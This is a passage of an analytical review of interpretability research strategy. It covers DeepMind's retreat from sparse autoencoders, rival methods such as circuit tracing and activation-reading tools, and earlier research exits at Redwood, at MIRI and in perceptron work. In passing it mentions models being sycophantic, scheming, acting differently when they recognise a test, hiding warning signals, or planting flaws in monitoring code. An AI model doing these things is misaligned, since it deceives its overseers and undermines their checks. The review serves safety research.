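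But Potts concedes that he had no example of interpretability making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such testing stops working. He also advises the field to diversify away from AI safety, so some of his reasons for staying are scientific ones that a safety team doesn't share.

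### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered the December decision with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. One reason he gives for seeking full understanding, even though simpler methods are useful sooner, is that a model's behaviour alone may not show which of two explanations is right, for example when the model might be scheming. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

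The second reason is that future systems will probably be very different from today's. A safety method is more likely to keep working on them if developers know why it works, or they will at least be able to foresee its failure. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually, and thinks their users are just hoping the methods last long enough. Google DeepMind's probes give his argument some support, since the first versions failed when prompts were much longer than those in the training data. But the team found this failure by testing, and fixed it without fully understanding Gemini.

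Nanda had said the balance was shifting the other way because researchers could now directly study the behaviours that worry them, such as a model acting differently because it recognises a test. This had become possible only very recently, as models became more capable. If future models keep making more of these problems visible, researchers will have less need to prepare for them in the abstract.

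Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback, which was DeepMind's main complaint about its own year with SAEs. He proposes two kinds of measurement. The first starts with written explanations of when each feature is active. A researcher predicts the activity from the explanations alone, puts the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones, and checks whether the model still performs as well. The SAE latent labelled "living room" would do badly on this test, because its label wrongly implies that it is active on the French phrase. The usual curve of reconstruction against sparsity would not reveal the mistake, because it doesn't involve explanations.

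Gao's second measurement concerns circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. It uses causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's activations with those from other inputs, chosen so that the swap shouldn't affect the model's performance if the proposed explanation is right. If performance drops, something in the explanation is wrong or missing.

Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and work upwards. He counts this as good news because it leaves plenty of room to improve. But the incentives are a problem, because a researcher who spends a year confirming an old result under a stricter test has a paper that looks no more impressive than the old one. Gao's solution is for the field to value rigour more. His measurements are clearly better tests of understanding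 than reconstruction error, but they don't show how much understanding a particular safety problem requires, which DeepMind's team would still want to know.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questioned whether the goal makes sense. If the goal is for a person to understand the whole model, it is unattainable, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Perhaps the person only has to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but a perfect answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it false. A more modest aim is an answer that is much more reliable than pragmatic methods can give. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but researchers have since found that when they switch off one component of a model, others take over its function, and that some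 components make the model's final answer less likely. The commenter added that someone who settles for the more modest aim might as well call the work pragmatic.

The same commenter liked most of the research Gao listed and wanted it in the field's portfolio, partly because it may carry over to very different systems. So the two may disagree very little about what to do next. Their dispute is mostly about whether an impossible ideal is a good way to motivate the work.

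Another commenter gave a reason for ambitious work that Gao had not. Pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal and then select or train models to remove it, which can teach a model to hide the signal without fixing its cause. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly, so ambitious interpretability would remain useful for longer if it worked in time. The commenter thought an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, most of the tests that SAEs had failed by March 2025 came far too early, but almost no agenda could fail that standard within the period a researcher plans for.

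### Ngo and Shah on breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on DeepMind's December announcement. He distrusted how the team chose projects, which was to consider how the work would help with advanced AI, whether it would pay off within about ten years, and whether the team was especially well placed to do it. He thinks this approach steers people away from the most important discoveries, since those often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories.

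Ngo also complained that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the problem of misaligned AI. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, replied that many people believe modest, cumulative work can greatly reduce the risk. He thinks nearly all progress happens this way, so anyone who believes such work could succeed here should generally prefer it. He was defending his own organisation's strategy, but many researchers elsewhere hold the same view.

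When pressed, Ngo drew a finer distinction between work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians or company leaders, engineering to make models safer, and science that could reveal something basic about intelligence. He wanted more of the science, and feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim at engineering but drift into persuasion. He still considered that approach much more principled than the main targets of his criticism, and he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. But he thought engineering reduces the risk only if people get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. Shah agreed that almost any part of the field might make things worse, but expected the engineering work to do substantial good overall.

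The interpretability team's work since then is a partial answer to the fear of drift. Its probes run in public versions of Gemini, which is plainly engineering. But in the week of the announcement, Nanda also named a use close to what Ngo feared. If a model puts a serious security flaw in a company's monitoring code, it might only have been confused, and the company won't respond properly unless somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. Producing this evidence for decision-makers seems valuable even so.

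Ngo's objection is hard to test as an argument about breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin were chosen because they succeeded, and nobody has a list of the equally curious people whose work led nowhere. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. The objection also fits DeepMind's SAE research less well than it first seems. By 2024, the team was trying to improve the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, which was neither open-ended, curiosity-driven research nor work on a practical task. Dropping that work did not prevent a breakthrough like Darwin's, although the two-week limits that came later might.

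### Training a model to interpret another

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published the same month, takes a third position. It accepts the pragmatists' demand for measurable tasks and the ambitious camp's view that networks build complicated things out of simpler ones, but it considers the ambitious route indirect and possibly hopeless. It proposes training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. Researchers pick a task that the assistant could do well only by learning about another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain neurons. They train the assistant on a very large amount of data and design it so that people can access what it has learned.

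One example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. Its encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a separate decoder must predict the model's behaviour from this list alone. The researchers train the system first on ordinary web text and then on answering people's questions about the model.

The design keeps the sparse middle layer of an SAE but changes its purpose. An SAE has to reproduce its input, so it uses latents for whatever makes up most of the activations, whereas the decoder needs only what predicts behaviour. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the reason for using sparse features is therefore that people can inspect them, and no longer that they resolve superposition. This approach avoids the dispute over whether a model has a true list of concepts, and it gives researchers a score that improves with more data and computing power.

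The weak point is whether the assistant can be trusted. A concept that matters only in rare situations will hardly improve predictions on web text, so training does little to make the encoder keep it. And an assistant that has learned how models usually behave could give a plausible answer without relying much on the activations. Limiting the assistant to a list of concepts helps, since a person can check whether its answer follows from the list. The post also suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test. In AuditBench, which appeared two months later, a similar tool called the activation oracle exposed one model's hidden views more often than the SAE tool did, which is somewhat encouraging.

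### OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits

In an ordinary language model, almost every neuron receives input from thousands of others, so explaining a single neuron soon involves most of the network. In 2025, Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI trained new models in which most of these connections have a weight of zero, which limits how many neurons each one receives input from. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried limiting how many neurons could be active at once, but this failed to get rid of polysemantic neurons.

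Gao compares the result with a well-known circuit from 2022 that explains how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contains more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and the explanation leaves out the model's other main type of component. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

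OpenAI's researchers also used a somewhat stricter check. They tested whether a circuit is sufficient by fixing every component outside it at its average value and seeing whether the model could still do the task. Earlier work took the average over examples of the task. The sentences about Mary and John all end where a name should follow, so those averages can still carry the information that a name comes next. The OpenAI researchers averaged over all of the training text, which removes this information.

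*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges considerable limits. The check is weaker than full causal scrubbing. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the circuits the researchers chose to present. The models are also tiny by current standards. Gao hopes the method could eventually produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million parameters. Gemma 2 9B, the model used in most of the SAE tests, is more than 75 times larger.

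Gao accepts that this method can't scale to the most advanced models. He thinks small models could reveal recurring patterns that make larger ones easier to explain, or that researchers could link a sparse model to one narrow part of an existing model. Neither had happened when he wrote. The result therefore supports the hope that somebody can build a network people understand, but it doesn't show that people can understand the networks companies use. It also doesn't support SAEs, because the method is meant to make the untangling that SAEs do unnecessary.

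### Circuit tracing at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers kept working on large commercial models. In 2025 they published a method called circuit tracing, which uses transcoders instead of SAEs. Because each transcoder represents a layer's computation in terms of latents, researchers can estimate how strongly a latent in one layer influences those in later layers, and draw the connections as a graph.

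Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A latent for Dallas activated one for Texas, and the latents for "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". Templeton and colleagues had found similar intermediate steps in 2024, when they asked about the state where Kobe Bryant played, but they could only switch off latents one at a time and see how the answer changed. Circuit tracing also shows which latents influence which others. Researchers used it to find that a model chooses rhymes in advance when writing poetry and uses some of the same concepts in different languages.

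These are the best results so far for the dictionary approach, because they use latents to explain how a model reaches an answer. But by April 2025 the researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Like an SAE, a transcoder can fail to reproduce part of what the model computes. That part is missing from the graph, so the explanation can look complete when it omits part of the real cause. Gao counts circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability, but says it gives up some rigour to work on the largest models.

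### Reading activations as text

Anthropic's newer tools no longer use a learned dictionary. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, use a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. This text replaces the latents in the middle of the autoencoder, so researchers don't have to work out afterwards what each latent means, a step that caused many of the errors in *AxBench*.

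However, the describing model can make things up. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that it may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that it is a black box, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. For example, an activation might record only that a prompt is laid out like an exam question. If the describing model has learned that such prompts often make models suspicious, it might write that the model thinks it is being tested. An auditor would then report evaluation awareness that may not exist. An SAE latent can also be mislabeled, but researchers can at least check what it responds to, because its strength is calculated explicitly from the activations.

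One critic took this as a warning about pragmatic interpretability in general. The critic argued that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work but have to compete on practical tasks with people who skip it. The projects that survive will therefore be those that score well, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. On this view, natural language autoencoders could fail both as explanations and as monitors, because their descriptions don't explain a mechanism and aren't fully trustworthy. The first criticism is fair, but the second depends on how often the descriptions are wrong. A monitor that sometimes raises false alarms can still be useful if someone checks its alarms by other means.

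In July 2026, Anthropic published its paper on the "J-space". The associated tool, the J-lens, uses a backward pass (a calculation of how small changes in a model's activations would change what comes later) and presents the activations as tokens from the model's vocabulary. Outside researchers have used it on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. When the model was given an ambiguous sentence, such as the pun that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the Chinese phrase for "what does this mean" became active in the J-space. Steering the model away from this phrase changed its answer, which is some evidence that the J-lens had picked up part of the model's processing and not just a word associated with the text.

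Faithfulness is an open question here too. Researchers who built a variant, the R-lens, made small changes to the backward pass so that fewer errors build up, and they report clearer readings in the earlier layers. If two similar calculations give noticeably different readings, users need a way to decide which is more accurate. WorkspaceBench is an attempt to provide one. It contains 3,356 questions about the intermediate values a model computes on the way to its answer, and researchers can use it to score tools that turn activations into text by whether they get those values right.

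Both tools can reveal something in a large model's activations that nobody named in advance. This supports part of the goal behind SAEs, though it doesn't vindicate SAEs themselves. DeepMind's team had never abandoned that part, and had come to see it as what SAEs did best. The other part of the goal was an account complete enough to rule out dangerous behaviour, and a description in words or a list of active tokens comes no closer to this than an SAE did. Circuit tracing is the only one of Anthropic's three methods that depends on a learned dictionary, so it is the best argument that DeepMind was too pessimistic about the whole family of dictionary-based methods.

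Amodei's target of 2027 is close, and even the most successful tool on AuditBench often missed the hidden behaviour. The test ran its auditing agent on a small model and included none of Anthropic's newer tools, but reliable detection of most problems still looks a long way off.

### Did the field follow?

The number of people working on each agenda would be the most direct measure of whether others followed DeepMind. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on this agenda full time. This range is so wide that even a large change in a year could fall within it.

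The entry's list of people shows how loose the category is. It includes Dario Amodei, who runs a company, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Lee Sharkey, first author of the review that set out the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the 2025 paper on the auditing game among the agenda's outputs. That paper has 35 authors, including Chris Olah. This is already more people than the low estimate, so the estimate must include only a small part of most of these people's time, or none of it.

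The estimate's timing is a bigger problem. The review came out in mid-December 2025, about two weeks after DeepMind's team had called on others to join it. Hardly anyone could have changed jobs or research plans by then, so the estimate must mostly describe people who were already doing this kind of work. Some of that work, including the auditing paper, dates from before the team named the approach. The estimate is therefore a baseline for measuring a shift, and a later edition with the same categories could show whether the number grew.

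Counting papers about SAEs has other drawbacks. A paper from the summer of 2025 may describe experiments planned a year earlier. Papers that criticise SAEs count the same as papers that improve them, and several from 2026 do both. The total can also rise while interest falls. If the number of SAE papers grew by half while the number of interpretability papers doubled, SAEs' share of the field would drop by a quarter. DeepMind's free Gemma Scope SAEs also made such papers much easier to write, and the second release came nine months after the team had stepped back.

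The published work shows that researchers did not abandon SAEs en masse. In 2026, researchers outside DeepMind were still proposing new ways to train SAEs and steer with them, and Anthropic was still using SAEs to audit its models. Some movement away from SAEs came before DeepMind's announcement, as when Tan changed subject in December 2024. Part of any later shift would probably have happened without the announcement, because the disappointing results were already public.

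## Records of earlier exits: Redwood Research, MIRI and neural networks after 1969

Other groups had moved away from disappointing research agendas before DeepMind's team did. Redwood Research, a small AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, turned away from interpretability itself around the start of 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, scaled back its main research programme in 2020. Around 1970, many researchers gave up on neural networks, well over a decade before a good way of training large ones became widely known. These groups acted on very different kinds of evidence, and only the exit from neural networks is old enough to judge with much confidence.

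### Redwood's injury classifier

An early Redwood project tried to build a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake. The researchers worried that people may one day use powerful AI where a single failure would be a catastrophe, so good average behaviour wouldn't be enough. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. The system was given three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. One language model generated candidate sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to contain an injury.

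Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training it on them. Redwood did this in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

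| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures took twice as long to find after the training, but the classifier missed just as many injuries in ordinary text as before. The random sample was too small to show much. If the training had halved the true failure rate, the classifier would miss one injury on average in a sample this size, but it would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time. The low number of misses came mainly from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The original classifier did equally well at that threshold.

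Ziegler gave a much more negative account in September 2022, four months after the paper, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The group had aimed for a system in which nobody could find a failure, and "fell well short" of it. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave a 0.1% chance of an injury, low enough to let the sentence through. Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, in which case the doubled times overstated its robustness. Redwood said it regretted the tone of its first blog post about the project, which had given a misleading impression of success, and added a note to that post.

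Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work, because it could identify too many mistakes of its own. The classifier was too small to fit the adversarial examples. The group had updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. They also had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them to describe borderline injuries instead of obvious ones.

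The task was also flawed because the classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence, whereas Redwood was most worried about AI systems competent enough to cause a catastrophe on purpose. A larger model would have scored better, but nobody would have learned much about that danger. The group planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically.

This was a reasonable response to one badly executed project. But every project has flaws, so a group that always blames the execution will never abandon a research direction. DeepMind's team also had to judge whether the execution was at fault when its sparse probes performed worse, and it did so partly by retraining its SAEs on chat data and testing again. Redwood had not run a second test like this when it wrote its takeaways, so it had weaker grounds than DeepMind for either leaving or staying.

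### Redwood leaves interpretability

Redwood had been doing interpretability research for about a year by then. Its researchers had found the circuit for sentences about Mary and John that Leo Gao later compared with his sparse models. They had also developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations, which Gao recommends. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who were both central to the work, describe how it ended. They recorded the conversation after DeepMind's decision, so they spoke with hindsight.

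Causal scrubbing caused some of the disappointment. It let Redwood score how good an explanation was, and the group applied it to various explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. Buck Shlegeris had thought some of these were good, and the low scores shook him.

Ryan Greenblatt's own research, most of which he never published, was equally discouraging. He studied how models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was", a behaviour he chose because it matters a lot to a model's overall predictions. He thinks researchers usually choose behaviours that are likely to be easy to explain. He separated the effects of single words from those of combinations of words, and read a very large number of examples. He found many small rules of thumb that partly corrected one another, but no simple way to write them down, and the only obvious way to reproduce the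 model's predictions was to train another model.

In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a reader whom another commenter calls Ryan, presumably Greenblatt, set a demanding standard for explanations of a model. Researchers who understood a model well enough should be able to build one that performs as well as the original would have after 90% of its training. The explanations available in 2023 typically performed worse than far smaller models, even though researchers had chosen which behaviours to explain. The same reader also estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

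That standard applies to understanding a model from its smallest parts up, and the commenter thought less detailed methods could be useful without meeting it. The low scores therefore counted much more against a hope like Olah's than against modest uses such as finding clues for an audit.

Redwood reconsidered the whole agenda in December 2022. During a week's break in a training course on interpretability, Shlegeris asked himself whether the work made sense. He and Greenblatt also considered which safety problems require looking inside a model. For many of these, the best first project didn't involve producing explanations that people could understand.

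Redwood also tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and began with complicated methods inspired by causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, but Greenblatt says the group was slow to find this out. Redwood had therefore learned to try simple methods first about two years before DeepMind's probing experiment, after making much the same mistake.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris now think Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability". But moments earlier, Shlegeris had said the group's main error was to demand too clear a path from each project to a final use. He said it should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope and reported whatever looked interesting. If he is right, interpretability was a reasonable subject that Redwood studied in a poor way. He also says he now considers interpretability worthwhile, though for different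 reasons from the ones he started with.

Temperament also seems to have affected the decision. Shlegeris says that he and Greenblatt tend to hold on to their original goal and get annoyed when they can't reach it, whereas Neel Nanda looks for something good he can still do. Two groups with the same results could therefore make different choices without either misreading the evidence.

Redwood later worked on AI control. Its first paper on the subject took an average of two or three people about four months, and Shlegeris attributes some of this speed to luck. This suggests that the researchers were productive after they moved, but nobody can know what they would have produced if they had stayed. Other groups kept going, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* about ten months after Shlegeris's week in the classroom. Redwood took no part in the wave of SAE research that followed.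 It avoided an investment that later disappointed many people, although it had no evidence about SAEs when it left.

For a long time outsiders could only guess why Redwood had stopped working on interpretability. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggests that it stopped because anything one might do with interpretability is probably easier without it. This guess was close to the truth. But one commenter worried that newcomers might follow Redwood out of the field without understanding why it had left, just as others had followed it in.

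### MIRI's unpublished research

MIRI's exit is even harder to assess. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI, which it hoped would let people build systems with transparent thinking and controllable aims. It wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that produces nearly all modern AI systems. By the end of 2019, MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results.

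A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. The update doesn't mention any particular experiment or proof that went wrong. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was mistaken.

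Time was important to Soares's argument because he believed that researchers have to solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. If a programme needs thirty more years and AGI arrives in fifteen, the programme won't help even if its theory is correct. MIRI therefore only had to judge that progress was too slow, and that people who stayed to rescue the work would have less time to look for something better. It could leave without finding out why progress was slow.

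The argument holds only if a better approach can be found. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment, and they had no replacement when they wrote the update. DeepMind's team was in an easier position in March 2025 because it already had model diffing and other projects to move to. A group with no good alternative loses less by continuing a bad agenda, so Soares needed to be more confident that the 2017 research was hopeless, or that a search would find something better.

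As MIRI moved away from its 2017 research, some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began new experiments. Its parallel work on the mathematical theory of agents continued to produce papers. MIRI partly credited the pandemic for the change of direction, because many of its researchers had moved into shared houses in the countryside during that time. They found that working so closely gave them quicker feedback and led them to change course more often. Leaving the 2017 research was the biggest of these changes.

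MIRI kept most of the research secret by default and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. It admitted the failure in its update, but outsiders have no results to examine and can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. Secrecy also meant that only people who had worked on MIRI's programme knew enough to take it further, so nobody else could correct the mistake if MIRI left too early. By contrast, anyone can download Gemma Scope and continue from where DeepMind stopped.

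About three years later, MIRI (2024) announced that it would concentrate on policy and on communicating with the public. One reader welcomed this, arguing that AI development has to slow down if alignment research can't speed up, but wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge would be good at policy work. The new strategy extends the reasoning of 2020 from one research programme to technical research as a whole. It is too early to judge the result, and a setback for MIRI's policy work wouldn't show that the abandoned research would have succeeded.

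### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a neural network that learned from examples to sort inputs into two groups. Rosenblatt and others hoped such networks would lead to intelligent machines. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these networks can't do.

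The simplest perceptron makes decisions in the same way as a linear probe, answering yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. This task is called exclusive or, or XOR. It has to answer no to (0, 0), yes to (1, 0), yes to (0, 1) and no to (1, 1), which in that order requires

$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

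No weights can satisfy all of these conditions, so more training data can't help. If both weights are above θ, their sum is above 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, the sum is also above θ, which contradicts the last condition.

Beyond this example, Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons that add up the outputs of many fixed units, each of which takes input from part of a picture. They proved that such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one unit takes input from every point in the picture. They found a similar obstacle to telling whether a figure is in one piece. A perceptron whose units each cover only a small area can't do either task, however many units it has.

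A network with one more layer of adjustable units solves XOR easily. In one such network, the first unit outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same with a threshold of 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For (1, 0) the result is 1 − 0 = 1, so the network outputs 1. For (1, 1) it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the network outputs 0.

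People could set such weights by hand for a small problem, but they had no good general method for a network to learn them. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags behind and holds back the rest. Minsky and Papert conjectured that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", but they did not prove that the problem was unsolvable.

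Backpropagation later provided the missing method. Suppose a unit in the middle of a network computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs x_i with weights w_i, and passes on σ(z). The final unit gives this value a weight v and adds it to the values from other units to produce the output y. If the correct output is t and the error is E = ½(y − t)², then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i}=(y-t)\,v\,\sigma'(z)\,x_i$$

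This formula shows how a small change in w_i would affect the error, and so whether to increase or decrease w_i. In a perceptron, σ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Its slope σ′(z) is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the formula doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve makes the slope nonzero. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight on the error, working backwards from the output through every layer.

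### How the theorems became a verdict

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, compares the original dispute with later accounts of it. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress, so researchers had to abandon them. Their theorems are correct but don't support this, because they concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert only conjectured that larger networks would have similar limits. People who repeated the theorems and the conjecture together made the conjecture sound proven.

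Supporters of neural networks could have refuted the conjecture by training a larger network to do something impressive, but they didn't know how. Their failure could then look like confirmation. It was some evidence that the problem was hard, but few people were working on it, and even fewer after the verdict spread.

Olazaran thinks the official reading prevailed because of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority, and the claim that neural networks had failed helped to justify its position. The researchers had found the results much more open to interpretation.

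It is hard to say how much funding neural networks lost because of the book. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a summary of the history, notes that Olazaran quotes an official of the US Office of Naval Research on how small its support for Rosenblatt was compared with the money that the defence research agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI. That gap already existed while the navy was funding Rosenblatt, so a book published in 1969 can't have caused it. The controversy goes back to the late 1950s and early 1960s, and Olazaran's 1993 history deals separately with how three research groups ended their work. The book probably strengthened a decline that also had other causes.

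Papert (1988) also objects to the simple version of the story, comparing it to a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had been given a part. He admits he was not a neutral observer, and he had an interest in playing down the book's effect. But Olazaran, who had no such interest, also concluded that the official history was misleading.

A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s. The field revived in the second half of the 1980s, when backpropagation became widely known. Today's language models are neural networks trained with it, so the conjecture was clearly wrong. It is harder to say whether leaving in 1970 was a mistake, because computers were so slow that even a good training method might have achieved little for years. Researchers who spent the decade on something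 else may have lost less than the field's later success suggests.

A small, continued effort to train networks with more layers would have been much easier to defend than either keeping many researchers in the field or leaving it altogether. It would have needed few resources and addressed the one question on which the wider verdict on neural networks depended.

Critics have similarly used DeepMind's decision to argue against mechanistic interpretability in general, although the tests covered only particular SAEs. The evidence against SAEs is also less final than Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer perceptrons, because a better SAE could reverse a benchmark result.

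The perceptron case is easy to overuse, however, because people remember it only because neural networks came back. Most abandoned methods have no famous revival, and a researcher who stayed with every one of them in case it recovered would nearly always be wrong.

### What it costs to change subject

Researchers who leave an agenda lose some of the benefit of their experience, even when leaving is the right decision. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this loss across science and technology in *The pivot penalty in research*. The paper appeared in *Nature* two months after DeepMind's decision, although an earlier version had circulated as a working paper. According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), the main analysis covers 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015.

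For papers, the measure compares the journals a researcher cites in a new paper with those they cited in earlier work. It equals one minus the cosine similarity between the two citation patterns. If someone used to cite journals A and B equally often and now cites B and C equally often, the similarity is 0.5, so the pivot size is also 0.5. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites entirely different journals scores 1.

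Hill and colleagues found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work. After a large pivot, papers were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the 5% most cited. Patents followed a similar pattern. The decline appeared across fields, career stages and funding arrangements.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a useful check because many scientists changed subject at once for a reason unrelated to how their old work was going. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because so many people needed the information, but the impact was smaller the further their authors had moved from their earlier subjects. Choosing an important new subject can therefore make up for some, but not all, of the penalty.

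The main results are still correlations, and scientists who change subject in ordinary times may differ from those who don't. If people tend to move when their work is going badly, some of the apparent penalty existed before they moved. An independent review of the working paper, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), also suggests the timing of rewards as another possible explanation. It criticises the use of journals instead of fields, and says the study doesn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. For example, a newcomer might bring a method that the new field lacks, which may help other people's papers more than the newcomer's own.

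Citations are also a poor measure of what a safety team wants. A probe that blocks cyberattacks in Gemini could be more useful than a much-cited paper, and MIRI's secret research could not be cited, however good it was.

The penalty probably matters much less for DeepMind's move than for MIRI's. SAE and probe researchers work on the same models, use much of the same code and cite many of the same papers. Josh Engels went from testing SAE probes to building probes for Gemini, where most of what he had learned was still useful. A mathematician who takes up policy has to learn a new subject and win the trust of new people, as MIRI's reader pointed out.

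Whether a move is worth the penalty also depends on what the researcher would have achieved by staying. Suppose moving makes someone's work 30% less valuable than that of an equally able person who already knows the new subject, and that the old and new subjects were equally valuable before. The researcher still does better by moving if work on the old agenda has lost half its value, but not if it has lost only a fifth.

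## Formal models of when to leave an agenda

A researcher gains by moving only if the old agenda has lost enough of its value, and a team usually has to judge that loss from a few disappointing tests. Statisticians, economists and philosophers of science have each worked on part of this problem. Their models can't settle a case like DeepMind's, because nobody knows the right inputs, but they help identify the inputs people disagree about. The probabilities, headcounts and values in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates for SAEs or any real team.

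### How much a failure should lower confidence

Suppose researchers give an agenda a 30% chance of being transformative. A transformative agenda would beat the baseline on half of all fair tasks, and any other agenda would beat it on a tenth. Out of 100 agendas with this 30% chance, 15 of the 30 transformative ones and 63 of the other 70 would fail to beat the baseline on their first task. Transformative agendas account for 15 of these 78 failures, so one failure lowers the chance from 30% to about 19%.

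Each further independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9. After n failures, the probability P that the agenda is transformative satisfies

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{n}$$

If the tasks suit the method and the failures are independent, four failures lower P to about 4%, which looks like a strong case for leaving. The table shows how the result changes when either assumption is wrong.

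| Assumption (illustrative) | After one failure | After four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fair tasks, independent failures | 19% | 4% |
| Tasks suit the method badly, so even a transformative agenda wins only 20% of the time | 28% | 21% |
| Fair tasks, but a 20% chance of a shared flaw that makes the method fail every test | 19% | 12% |

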